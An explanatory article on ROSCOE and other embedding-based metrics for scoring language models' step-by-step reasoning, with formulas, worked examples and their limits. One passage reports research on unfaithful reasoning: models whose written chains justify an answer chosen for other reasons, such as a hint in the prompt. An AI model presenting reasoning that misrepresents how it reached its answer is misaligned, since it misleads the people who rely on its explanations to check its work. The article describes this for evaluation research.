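# Embedding-based metrics for evaluating reasoning explanations: ROSCOE, related step-similarity scores and their limits

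## Reasoning chains, sentence embeddings and how a metric is tested

Embedding-based metrics for reasoning explanations automatically score the step-by-step solutions that language models write. A neural network turns each sentence of a solution into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the metric computes how close these embeddings are to those of the question, the solution's other sentences or a trusted solution. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues at Meta AI introduced the best-known set of these metrics, ROSCOE, in a 2022 paper of the same name. The main alternative is to have a language model grade the solution.

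### Chain, step, source and reference

The source is the problem statement together with its question, such as "Maria has 12 eggs. She uses 5 in a cake. How many eggs are left?" A model might respond, "Maria starts with 12 eggs. The cake takes 5 of them. 12 − 5 = 7, so 7 eggs are left." This response is a reasoning chain, and each of its three sentences is a step. A reference chain is a trusted solution to the same problem, usually written by a person. Terms vary between papers. Golovneva and colleagues call the chain a "hypothesis", while the survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) calls it a "trace" and the source a "query".

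The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. Most researchers split at sentences or blank lines, but some models put a blank line after every short equation and others write long paragraphs. For *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 mathematical solutions with expert labels, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones so that each step would hold one complete piece of reasoning. How a solution is split affects any metric that averages over steps or picks out the worst one.

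A reference-free score needs only the source and the chain. A reference-based score also needs a reference chain, which someone has to write, and it may penalize a correct solution that takes a different route. In the egg example, a model's chain could use 5 + 7 = 12 where the reference has "subtract 5 from 12", and it might receive a lower score despite being correct.

### Why anyone grades the steps

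A reasoning chain can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer, so checking the final answer against an answer key, though easy and enough for many purposes, misses some errors. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts such cases from a small Qwen model. Sometimes the error cancels out, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |x|. Sometimes the model generalizes from a few examples, and the rule happens to hold. The "miracle steps" of the title are passages where the working goes wrong and the correct value then appears without any derivation.

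Zheng and colleagues counted how often solutions with correct final answers contained an error. The solutions came from twelve open models of the Qwen and LLaMA families, and experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, 259 of the 500 solutions with correct answers (51.8%) contained an error. The share was 32.2% on OlympiadBench, 18.8% on the easier competition problems of MATH, and 3.5% on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K.

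The 51.8% therefore covers only chains with a correct final answer on the hardest of four problem sets. It also depends on a broad definition of error, since the experts could mark a missing justification as well as a false statement. Zheng and colleagues dropped any solution for which fewer than three of the five experts agreed on the label, which removed about 30% of their material.

The figure describes open models from 2024 and can't be used to estimate the rate in today's models. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report that models have since become too strong for the competition problems on their testing platform, MathArena, which now uses questions from new research papers. But models still reach correct answers through inadequate reasoning. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) found solutions by Google's Gemini 3 Flash that reach the correct answer without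 justifying it. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers of three small models. It counts reasoning as flawed if it falls below 0.8 on the paper's own score, so the percentage depends on that cut-off.

Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, studied chains by ten models that had to reason from supplied passages. Human annotators marked each step that contradicted the passages or did not follow from them. Of the chains with at least one such step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues instead measured how many of the chains with correct answers were flawed, so the two percentages are not comparable. Pham and colleagues chose their test chains from those on which model judges had disagreed, which makes the set harder than ordinary output.

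Zheng and colleagues point out that training a model by rewarding correct final answers also rewards every flawed reasoning chain that happens to end in one.

Steps can be wrong in different ways, which affects what a similarity score can detect. Lee and Hockenmaier separate grounding, whether a step agrees with the source, from validity, whether it is free of errors of logic and calculation. Their example is the false step "Albert Einstein died in 1965". The step is ungrounded if the source gives the year as 1955. It is invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, because those premises lead to 1955. ROSCOE and related metrics score only the written text, so they don't measure whether a chain reflects the computation that produced the model's answer, a separate property that some authors also call "faithfulness".

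### Sentence embeddings and cosine similarity

An encoder is a neural network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called the sentence's embedding. The list has the same length for every sentence, commonly several hundred numbers, so one can treat it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The individual numbers have no meaning that a person could name. The useful information is in the arrow's direction, because suitable training makes the arrows for sentences with similar meanings point in similar directions.

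The training is contrastive, which means it uses sentences that belong together and sentences that do not. ROSCOE's own encoder starts from the one built by Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) in *SimCSE*. They took a network already trained on large amounts of text and trained it further on datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each opening sentence in these datasets, human writers had supplied one sentence that must be true if the opening sentence is, and one that must be false. The true sentence serves as the partner and the false one as a "hard negative", while the other sentences in the same training batch serve as further negatives.

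For each opening sentence the training procedure computes a loss:

loss = −log [ e^(s₊/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the sentence and its partner, the sum runs over the partner and all the negatives, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.1 and there is one negative. If the partner and the negative both have similarity 0.5 to the sentence, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the partner's similarity rises to 0.9 while the negative's stays at 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, which pulls partners together and pushes negatives away.

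A partner need not be a strict paraphrase. For example, "A man is making music" follows from "A man is playing a guitar on stage" but gives less detail. Gao and colleagues checked the resulting embeddings against human ratings of how similar two sentences are. On one standard set of ratings, the rank correlation, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was 84.9 with the true partners alone and 86.2 once they added the contradictions as hard negatives. They also trained a version without labelled pairs by passing the same sentence through the network twice, with different parts randomly switched off each time, and treating the two slightly different outputs as partners.

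The similarity in all of this is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. For embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The denominator is the product of the two arrows' lengths. For example, a toy encoder with two dimensions might turn "Maria has 12 eggs" into (3, 4), "There are a dozen eggs in Maria's kitchen" into (4, 3), and "The train leaves at noon" into (4, −3). All three arrows have length 5. For the two egg sentences, the dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. For the first egg sentence and the train sentence, the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the arrows are at right angles. The cosine between (3, 4) and (6, 8), which is twice as long but points the same way, is exactly 1 because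 length cancels out. The cosine between (3, 4) and (−3, −4) is −1 because they point in opposite directions.

Embeddings from language models tend to crowd into a narrow cone of the space, so even unrelated sentences have a fairly high cosine. Gao and colleagues discuss this problem, which contrastive training eases by spreading the sentences out. A cosine of 0.8 can therefore indicate a close match with one encoder but be weak evidence of similarity with another.

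### The metrics that ROSCOE extends

Automatic text comparison is much older than sentence encoders. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) proposed a family of measures that score a machine-written summary by counting the words and word sequences it shares with human-written ones. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

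Metrics that count shared words cannot detect a paraphrase. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example of the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". The candidate "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same but shares only one of the reference's four words, so its ROUGE-1 recall (the share of reference words recovered) is 0.25. "People like visiting places abroad" scores higher, at 0.5, because it shares two words, even though it means something else.

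BERTScore replaces exact matches with embeddings of tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model processes. A word's embedding depends on its context. BERTScore matches each reference token with the candidate token that has the highest cosine similarity to it, then averages these similarities to get the recall. The same calculation from the candidate to the reference gives the precision, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two. Zhang and colleagues also found that their raw scores crowded into only part of the possible range. They estimated a floor from a million random sentence pairs for each language and model, and rescaled the scores so that the floor became 0. This makes the scores easier to read without changing how texts rank.

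*Compression, Transduction, and Creation* (Deng, Tan and colleagues, 2021) introduces CTC, which measures how far the information in one text is grounded in another. Each token of text a receives a value between 0 and 1, the confidence that text b supports it. The direction of comparison matters because a long article can fully support a one-line summary, while the summary doesn't support most of the article. Deng and colleagues estimate the values in several ways, including BERTScore's nearest-token matching and a network trained to spot unsupported tokens. The network learns from texts in which a second model has filled in blanks without seeing the original. To score a summary's consistency with its article, CTC averages the values over all the summary's tokens.

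ROSCOE applies this one-directional idea of grounding to individual steps. Golovneva and colleagues object that the older metrics "evaluate the alignment of two texts as a whole". This is a handicap because an average can hide a bad step. If a chain has ten equally long steps, and the tokens of nine steps average 0.9 while those of the tenth, which is invented, average 0.2, the whole chain scores 0.83. A chain in which every step scores 0.83 and nothing is badly wrong gets the same result. One false step can invalidate an argument, but it has only a tenth of the weight in this average, and less in a longer chain.

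The older metrics also don't measure relations between steps. Shuffling a chain's sentences doesn't change its ROUGE-1 score. ROUGE, BERTScore and CTC don't compare one step with another, so they can't directly detect when step 6 repeats or contradicts step 2. This matters less for the kinds of text they were built to evaluate, such as summaries and translations.

### Testing a metric

To test a metric, researchers need chains of known quality. They can plant errors in correct chains or ask people to mark the errors in chains that models wrote. Each chain then has a label, good or bad, and a score from the metric. A useful metric should score the good chains higher.

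Suppose a metric scores two good chains, A and B, at 0.9 and 0.6, and two bad chains, C and D, at 0.7 and 0.4. There are four ways to pair a good chain with a bad one.

| Good chain | Bad chain | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.9) | C (0.7) | good |
| A (0.9) | D (0.4) | good |
| B (0.6) | C (0.7) | bad |
| B (0.6) | D (0.4) | good |

The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen good chain scores above a randomly chosen bad one, here 3/4 = 0.75. The name comes from a graph that yields the same number. Somers' D is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, here 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. If C had scored 0.6 and tied with B, the AUC would count the tie as half a success and rise to 3.5/4 = 0.875. Somers' D would count it as neither success nor failure and rise to 0.75. Newson (2002), in *Parameters behind "nonparametric" statistics*,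 gives the general relation D = 2 × AUC − 1. A perfect metric has D = 1 and AUC = 1, one no better than chance has D = 0 and AUC = 0.5, and one that gets every pair backwards has D = −1 and AUC = 0.

Golovneva and colleagues preferred Somers' D to Kendall's τ, a more common rank correlation, because of the way τ handles ties. The four chains make six pairs, and the simplest form of τ divides by all six, which gives (3 − 1)/6 = 0.33. But A and B have the same label, as do C and D, so those two pairs have no right order, and even a perfect metric would score only 4/6 = 0.67. Somers' D divides the first value by the second, so a perfect metric scores 1. SciPy, the software library that Golovneva and colleagues used, defines it as τ(X, Y)/τ(X, X), where X is the label and Y the score. The sign depends on how the label is coded, so the toy metric's D is 0.5 if 1 marks a good chain and −0.5 if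 1 marks a chain that contains an error.

Both measures use only the order of the scores. If the good chains had scored 0.81 and 0.80 and the bad ones 0.79 and 0.78, D would be 1, but a cut-off that separated them would have to fall between 0.79 and 0.80. Both measures are also unreliable in small samples. With four chains, reversing one correctly ordered pair lowers D by 0.5. Newson argues for reporting confidence intervals for this reason, and gives the example of two lecturers who mark the same 17 exam scripts and whose marks have a Kendall's τ of 0.35. The 95% interval runs from −0.11 to 0.69, so the data are consistent with anything from no agreement to a good deal of it.

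## How ROSCOE turns sentence similarity into scores

ROSCOE consists of 18 separate scores, each ranging from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Thirteen of them compare embeddings, and the other five come from models that detect contradictions or rate the language. Eleven scores need only the source and the chain, while the other seven also need a reference chain. Golovneva and colleagues presented the set at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, and did not combine the scores into a single grade. *ReScorer*, a later paper from Amazon on explanations for product classification, describes ROSCOE's metrics and proposes its own technique for aggregation.

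Several scores are named after errors, which can mislead readers because a high value means the error is absent. For example, a Redundancy score of 0.98 indicates a chain with little or no redundancy.

### Nine types of error

Golovneva and colleagues decided what to measure by studying the errors that models make. They prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to explain its answers to logic and commonsense questions. They then read these explanations and reasoning chains published by other researchers, and sorted the errors into nine types. The examples in the table all use this problem: "A box holds 12 pencils. Ana has 3 boxes and gives away 6 pencils. How many pencils does she have left?"

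| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Faulty or unnatural language | "Ana have 36 pencil." |
| Factuality | A name, quantity or property does not match the source | "Each box holds 10 pencils." |
| Hallucination | The information is not in the source and is irrelevant or wrong | "Ana also buys two pens." |
| Redundancy | The information may be true, but the solution does not need it | "Ana gives away less than a full box." |
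| Repetition | A step restates an earlier one | "So there are 36 pencils," after a step that already gave the total |
| Missing step | The chain lacks something it needs to reach the answer | The chain stops at 36 |
| Coherency | Steps contradict each other or do not hang together | "Ana has 30 pencils left. She has none left." |
| Commonsense | The chain gets general knowledge wrong or lacks it | "Giving pencils away leaves Ana with more." |
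| Arithmetic | A calculation is wrong | "3 × 12 = 38" |

Factuality errors and hallucinations are similar. Golovneva and colleagues told their annotators to mark a factuality error when a step contradicts the source but is still largely about the same things. The annotators judged the arithmetic in each step in isolation. If a chain goes from "3 × 12 = 38" to "38 − 6 = 32", only the first step has an arithmetic error, because 38 − 6 is 32.

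Golovneva and colleagues designed scores to detect most of the nine error types, but none for arithmetic errors. ROSCOE doesn't do calculations, so a miscalculation can lower a score only if it changes an embedding or the output of one of the other models.

### From steps to alignment values

ROSCOE first splits the chain into steps and the source, including its question, into sentences. Golovneva and colleagues split chains at sentence-ending periods in their annotation interface. The encoder then turns each step and each source sentence into an embedding.

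For each step, ROSCOE computes the cosine with every source sentence and keeps the highest. If h₁ to h_N are the steps of the chain and s₁ to s_T are the sentences of the source, the alignment value of step i is

align(hᵢ → s) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, sⱼ)] / 2

ROSCOE adds 1 to the cosine and halves the result, which converts it from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1. A cosine of 0 therefore gives an alignment of 0.5. This doesn't change which of two steps ranks higher, but it halves the gap between their scores. For example, cosines of 0.97 and 0.96 become 0.985 and 0.98.

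Deng and colleagues had already used the best-match rule for tokens in one version of CTC. ROSCOE extends it to whole steps, and the arrow in the formula shows the direction of the comparison. For h → s, ROSCOE matches each step to the closest source sentence. For s → h, it finds the closest step to each source sentence, which shows whether the chain has left part of the problem unused. Replacing s with r compares the chain with the reference in the same way.

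A step's alignment value depends only on the sentence closest to it. For example, the step "3 boxes of 12 pencils each" draws on two sentences of the pencil problem, but its value reflects only the closer one. Several steps can also match the same sentence, because the rule does not require one-to-one matches.

The pencil problem illustrates how the scores use these values. Its reference chain is "3 × 12 = 36 pencils in all. 36 − 6 = 30 pencils left." Chain A has the same wording but gets the multiplication wrong: "3 × 12 = 38 pencils in all. 38 − 6 = 32 pencils left." Chain B is correct but uses different steps: "6 pencils are half a box. 2.5 × 12 = 30 pencils left." The cosines below are invented for illustration.

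| Step | Highest cosine to a source sentence | Highest cosine to a reference step |
|---|---|---|
| A1: 3 × 12 = 38 pencils in all | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| A2: 38 − 6 = 32 pencils left | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| B1: 6 pencils are half a box | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| B2: 2.5 × 12 = 30 pencils left | 0.50 | 0.70 |

### Comparing the chain with the source

Faithfulness-Step is the mean alignment of the steps with the source:

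Faithfulness-Step = (1/N) Σᵢ align(hᵢ → s)

This score is meant to detect chains that misread the problem, misuse its information, or are vague or irrelevant, and it needs no reference. Chain A's alignment values are 0.80 and 0.75, so it scores 0.775, while Chain B's are 0.85 and 0.75, so it scores 0.80. Chain B, the correct one, scores higher only because its first step mentions a box and so resembles "A box holds 12 pencils." If the reference chain's first step had a cosine of 0.61 to the source, compared with 0.60 for Chain A's, and its second step had the same 0.50, the reference would score 0.7775, almost the same as Chain A, its faulty copy. The source contains neither 36 nor 38, so none of its sentences could favour the right number.

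A step that draws a conclusion is usually less similar to the source than a step that copies from it. One of the unaltered chains that Golovneva and colleagues print answers a logic puzzle in three steps: "Gary is red. All red things are nice. Gary is nice." The first two steps repeat source sentences word for word, and the third is the correct conclusion. The chain's Faithfulness-Step score is 0.740, the lowest of any unaltered chain in that set. Golovneva and colleagues attribute the low score to the last step.

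Short answers can also score too low. In one example, a story describes someone wrapping a tie for Father's Day, and the model must judge the claim that the present was for Christmas. Its reason for rejecting the claim, "because it was Father's Day", is correct but scores 0.635. In the same collection of stories, a chain that invents a nurse in a story about cooking an omelet scores 0.776.

Because Faithfulness-Step is an average, it can hide one bad step, as the older metrics do. ROSCOE has scores that pick out the worst-aligned step, but all of them need a reference. The embedding scores that compare a chain with the source alone either use averages or embed each text as a whole.

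Faithfulness-Step does not measure whether the written chain reflects the model's actual computation, which is another sense of faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful in this sense when the prompt influences the answer through the written chain. If the model can also take a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer, the reasoning is unfaithful, and the chain may look plausible without representing the computation behind it.

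Researchers have to interfere with a model to test whether it relied on its reasoning chain. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several methods, such as inserting a mistake into the chain and checking whether the final answer changes. It also recounts experiments in which a wrong answer suggested in the prompt changed a model's answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasoning. Faithfulness-Step gives a chain the same score whether the model relied on it or wrote it to justify an answer it had already chosen.

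A second version, Faithfulness-Token, adds the alignment of single tokens:

Faithfulness-Token = [1/(N + M)] Σᵢ [align(hᵢ → s) + Σⱼ align_token(hᵢⱼ → s)]

Here M is the number of tokens in the chain and hᵢⱼ is token j of step i. The metric matches each token to its closest token anywhere in the source. Every step and every token has the same weight, so the tokens dominate the score. In a chain with two steps and 20 tokens, the step values supply only 2 of the 22 terms.

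Informativeness-Step, or Info-Step, combines both directions:

Info-Step = ½ [ (1/T) Σₜ align(sₜ → h) + (1/N) Σᵢ align(hᵢ → s) ]

The first term is lower when the chain leaves source sentences unused, and the second is Faithfulness-Step. If the three sentences of the pencil problem have highest cosines of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 to the steps of Chain A, their alignment values are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, with a mean of 0.75. With a Faithfulness-Step of 0.775, Info-Step is then (0.75 + 0.775)/2 = 0.7625.

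A chain can score well on Info-Step by copying the source. In an example from Golovneva and colleagues, a model was asked what happened first in a Russian campaign against the fortress of Azov, and it reproduced most of the passage instead of reasoning about it. Annotators marked the chain as redundant, but its Info-Step score was 0.966 because nearly every sentence in the chain had a match in the source, and vice versa.

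### Comparing steps with each other

The two repetition scores also need no reference. They compare each step with every earlier step and use the most similar pair:

Repetition-Step = [1 − max cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)] / 2, over all pairs with j < i

Repetition-Token = 1 − max [ (1/Mᵢ) Σₗ align_token(hᵢₗ → hⱼ) ], over all pairs with j < i

Repetition-Token matches each of the Mᵢ tokens in the later step to its closest token in the earlier step and averages the similarities, ignoring token order. Repetition-Step compares the embeddings of the two whole steps, and Golovneva and colleagues consider it more robust to changes in context.

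An exact repeat has a cosine of 1 and gives a Repetition-Step score of 0. If the most similar pair of steps has a cosine of 0, the score is 0.5. A chain can exceed 0.5 only if every pair has a negative cosine, so a chain with no repetition will often score well below 1. A single-step chain has no pairs, so it receives no repetition score.

Because the score uses the most similar pair of steps, one repeat is enough to lower it, however long the chain is. Two steps with parallel wording can lower it too. In another of the real examples, Mary has 2 potted plants on each of 40 window ledges, receives 18 more, and gives away 1 from each ledge. The model solves this correctly in four steps and repeats nothing, but one step multiplies 2 by 40 and another multiplies 1 by 40 in almost the same words. The chain's Repetition-Step score is 0.001, which implies a cosine of about 0.998 between two of its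 steps.

### Comparing the chain with a reference

Reasoning Alignment is the mean alignment of the steps with the reference chain:

Reasoning Alignment = (1/N) Σᵢ align(hᵢ → r)

For Chain A, the values are (1 + 0.97)/2 = 0.985 and (1 + 0.96)/2 = 0.98, with a mean of 0.9825. For Chain B, they are 0.775 and 0.85, with a mean of 0.8125. Chain A scores 0.17 higher, even though it is wrong and Chain B is right. Golovneva and colleagues call this kind of comparison the most straightforward way to evaluate a chain's correctness, but it is only as good a measure of correctness as resemblance to the reference is.

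Redundancy uses the lowest value instead of the mean:

Redundancy = minᵢ align(hᵢ → r)

The rationale is that a step with no counterpart in the reference is probably unnecessary. Chain A scores 0.98 and Chain B 0.775. Chain B's low score comes from the step "6 pencils are half a box", which has no counterpart because the reference doesn't count in boxes. But Chain B needs that step to get from 3 boxes to 2.5.

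Missing Step reverses the direction. Each step of the reference looks for its closest step in the chain, and the lowest value counts:

Missing Step = minᵢ align(rᵢ → h)

Chain A again scores 0.98. Suppose Chain B's step "2.5 × 12 = 30 pencils left" is the best match for both reference steps, with a cosine of 0.70 to the first and 0.65 to the second. The alignment values are 0.85 and 0.825, and the score is 0.825. Chain B omits the total of 36 pencils, but its method doesn't need that number.

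A useful step may state a fact that everyone knows but the source leaves out. Hallucination therefore penalizes a step only if it lies far from both the source and the reference:

Hallucination = 1 − maxᵢ { [1 − align(hᵢ → s)] × [1 − align(hᵢ → r)] }

The product is small if either factor is small, so a close match in one text makes up for a poor match in the other. For Chain A's two steps, the products are 0.20 × 0.015 = 0.003 and 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005. Subtracting the larger product from 1 gives a score of 0.995. For Chain B, the products are 0.15 × 0.225 = 0.034 and 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, giving a score of 0.9625. The multiplication also compresses the scale. A step with a cosine of 0 to everything in both texts has a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it lowers the score only to 0.75. A score of 0.75 therefore means something different for Hallucination than for Faithfulness-Step.

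| Score | Needs a reference | Chain A (wrong) | Chain B (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness-Step | no | 0.775 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning Alignment | yes | 0.9825 | 0.8125 |
| Redundancy | yes | 0.98 | 0.775 |
| Missing Step | yes | 0.98 | 0.825 |
| Hallucination | yes | 0.995 | 0.9625 |

The wrong chain scores better on all four reference-based metrics. The cosines are invented, so the table shows only how the formulas handle such values, not how often a real encoder would produce them. The ranking also depends on the reference. A reference that counted in boxes would resemble Chain B more closely and could reverse the ranking.

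Two more alignment scores use the reference. Commonsense looks for knowledge that the chain lacks:

Commonsense = 1 − maxᵢ { [1 − align(rᵢ → h)] × [1 − align(rᵢ → s)] }

Suppose the source had given Ana "3 dozen pencils" and the reference included the step "a dozen is 12". If this step had an alignment of 0.6 with the source and 0.6 with the chain, the product would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the score would be 0.84. The other score, Semantic Coverage-Step, averages how well the steps of the reference align with the source, does the same for the chain, and takes the absolute difference between the two means. As Golovneva and colleagues print the formula, the score is lowest when the reference and the chain are equally well grounded, which is the opposite of the convention that 1 is best.

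### Whole-chain similarities

ROSCOE also embeds entire texts. Informativeness-Chain, or Info-Chain, compares the whole chain with the whole source and needs no reference. Semantic Coverage-Chain compares the whole chain with the whole reference:

Info-Chain = [1 + cos(h, s)] / 2

Semantic Coverage-Chain = [1 + cos(r, h)] / 2

Golovneva and colleagues group these two scores with Repetition-Step as the semantic similarity family (ROSCOE-SS). The ten scores that use alignment values form the semantic alignment family (ROSCOE-SA).

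When each text has a single embedding, a low score can't be traced to a particular step, and the effect of a small change is hard to predict. For example, two test chains each contain one planted negation, but their Info-Chain scores are 0.542 and 0.983. The first chain opens with the statement that a different phase of the moon does not occur about once a week, which contradicts the source. The second chain includes the source-based point that hunting can reduce a population to zero, but its conclusion is that the animal "will not be extinct". Golovneva and colleagues suggest that the second negation went undetected because the conclusion's wording does not overlap with the source.

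### Contradiction, perplexity and grammar

The five remaining scores need no reference and do not compare embeddings. Two of them, the logical inference family (ROSCOE-LI), use a natural language inference model, which estimates the probabilities that one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither.

ROSCOE uses the probability of contradiction, p_contr:

Self-Consistency = 1 − max p_contr(hᵢ, hⱼ), over all pairs of steps with j < i

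Source-Consistency = 1 − max p_contr(hᵢ, sⱼ), over all steps and source sentences

Both scores use the worst pair because a single contradiction can invalidate an argument. A chain of ten steps has 45 pairs of steps, and comparing it with a five-sentence source adds another 50. One false alarm among these pairs is enough to lower the score.

The model can also miss a contradiction. In one example, the source describes people standing in a line for beer and curry, and the question is whether this supports the claim that people are standing in line. The chain answers no, on the grounds that they are not "just" standing in line. The annotators marked a factuality error, but Source-Consistency was 0.976. Both scores compare two sentences at a time, so they cannot directly detect a conflict that appears only when three or more sentences are combined.

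The other three scores form the language coherence family, ROSCOE-LC. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case GPT-2 Large, an older and smaller OpenAI model. If the model assigns each token in a text of n tokens a probability pₖ given the tokens before it, then

PPL = exp[ −(1/n) Σₖ log pₖ ]

A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent, predictable text has low perplexity, so ROSCOE inverts it to make higher scores better. Perplexity-Chain is 1/PPL for the whole chain, and each token's context includes all the earlier steps. Perplexity-Step limits the context to earlier tokens in the same step, averages the steps' perplexities, and inverts the average. For example, two steps with perplexities of 10 and 40 have an average of 25, which gives a score of 0.04.

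The Grammar score is the mean probability that a step is grammatically acceptable. The probability comes from a classifier that Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer trained on CoLA, a collection of sentences labeled for grammatical acceptability. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (2020) used the classifier instead of perplexity to measure fluency, while ROSCOE includes both measures.

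Golovneva and colleagues used GPT-2 and the classifier without further training. The classifier gave a score of 0.053 to a chain with planted grammar errors, "One raise to any power be one, so our answer be 1". The chain's mathematics is correct, so the low score reflects only the language. The classifier gave another chain 0.982, even though Golovneva and colleagues had removed the verb "find" from it.

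### How the encoder learned from altered solutions

Thirteen of the 18 scores depend on the sentence encoder. General-purpose encoders are not ideal for these scores because they are trained to place paraphrases close together, and a solution is not a paraphrase of its problem. Golovneva and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the supervised SimCSE encoder on problems with step-by-step solutions.

Each training example consists of the source s as the anchor, the reference chain r as the positive, and an altered copy of the reference, h, as the hard negative. Training uses the loss that Gao and colleagues used for sentence pairs, which moves the problem's embedding closer to that of its correct solution and further from that of the altered one.

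Golovneva and colleagues produced the altered copies automatically, with twelve rules. Eight apply to any kind of text:

- repeat a step, remove one, swap two, or shuffle them all
- negate a step
- insert a step from another chain
- introduce a grammar error
- change the meaning of a step by replacing a name

The other four are for mathematics. They replace one number at random, replace one operation at random, shuffle all the numbers, or shuffle all the operations.

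The correct and altered solutions can be almost identical, so their cosines to the source start out very similar. The constant τ in the loss, which Golovneva and colleagues set to 0.05, magnifies the difference. Suppose the source has a cosine of 0.80 to the correct solution and 0.78 to the altered one. With no other negatives, the correct solution's share is 1/(1 + e^(−0.02/0.05)) = 0.60, and the loss is 0.51. If training lowers the second cosine to 0.60, the share rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02. In practice, with batches of 64 problems, each source has 127 negatives: its own altered solution, and the correct and altered solutions of the 63 other problems.

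The training problems came from seven datasets, which are also listed on the encoder's Hugging Face page, *roscoe-512-roberta-base*. Three cover mathematics (MATH, ASDIV and AQUA), two cover logical or deductive reasoning (ProofWriter and EntailmentBank), and two contain questions that require commonsense or unstated steps (EQASC and StrategyQA). Because the datasets differ greatly in size, Golovneva and colleagues drew 500,000 samples from each and allowed repeats. EntailmentBank has only 1,840 problems, so each of its training problems must have appeared more than 270 times on average, in correct or altered form.

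Training ran for five passes through this material. Every 100 steps, Golovneva and colleagues measured the average gap between correct and altered solutions, cos(s, r) − cos(s, h), on separate validation data, and they kept the version of the encoder with the largest gap. This replaced the usual check for SimCSE, which compares the encoder's similarities with human ratings of sentence pairs.

The effect is visible in a problem about a puppet show that begins at 2:00 p.m. and lasts an hour and a half. After one of the rules shuffled the operations in its solution, Info-Step fell to 0.005. This corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.99, so the encoder placed the altered solution almost opposite the problem. But the trained encoder did not do this reliably. An altered solution to a problem about 28 cents in coins scored 0.705, higher than the 0.561 for the correct calculation 10 − (3 +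 2) = 5 in another problem.

The encoder was fine-tuned on whole problems and whole solutions, but most ROSCOE scores use it to compare single steps with single sentences, a task the fine-tuning did not directly cover. Golovneva and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning helps with complete chains but may make the encoder worse at representing individual words and sentences. For comparison, they also computed the scores with the original SimCSE encoder and with all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose sentence encoder.

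Golovneva and colleagues later used the same twelve rules to create the planted errors on which they tested ROSCOE. The test chains came from separate portions of the datasets, but the encoder had already been fine-tuned on many examples of each kind of alteration.

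## What sentence similarity can and cannot register

ROSCOE's embedding scores use closeness of meaning as evidence of good reasoning. The main objection is that a step is valid when it follows from its premises, and a sentence can closely resemble its premises without following from them. Researchers have tested several parts of this objection on sentence encoders. None of the experiments used ROSCOE's own encoder, which Golovneva and colleagues trained on solutions with negated steps and changed numbers, so the results apply more to the method than to ROSCOE's exact scores.

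### Similarity has no direction

The cosine between two embeddings is the same in either order, but entailment has a direction. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, gives the example "A person in an orange shirt reaching up", which entails that a person is reaching up. The reverse doesn't hold, because a person reaching up may not be wearing an orange shirt. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) cites earlier work that makes the same point about single words: a symmetric measure can't represent the fact that every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog.

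Every cosine in ROSCOE's alignment value, h → s, is symmetric, so the arrow does not show whether the source entails the step. If the source mentions only a person reaching up and the step adds that the person wears an orange shirt, the cosine is the same as it would be with the two sentences swapped, although only the swapped step would be valid.

Some other ways of representing text allow a similarity score that depends on the order in which two texts are compared. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, describes box embeddings, which represent each text as a box instead of a vector. Suppose a 2 by 1 box lies inside a 4 by 3 box, so that they overlap in an area of 2. Dividing the overlap by the area of the small box gives 1, which indicates full containment, while dividing it by the area of the large box gives 0.17. Such boxes are hard to learn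 in many dimensions, because a box's volume is then the product of many lengths and tends towards zero.

The output of a natural language inference model, the kind ROSCOE uses for its contradiction scores, also depends on the order of the two sentences. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (Li, Wu and Cui, 2026) compared such a model with cosine similarity on 4,567 pairs of a Wikipedia sentence and a short proposition. In about half the pairs, human annotators had marked the proposition in that sentence. In the rest, the proposition came from a different sentence, often in the same article. The inference model classified 92.8% of the pairs correctly, with an AUC of 0.977, while cosine similarity barely separated matching pairs from non-matching ones. The task suited the inference model because the matching propositions were made up of words from the sentence.

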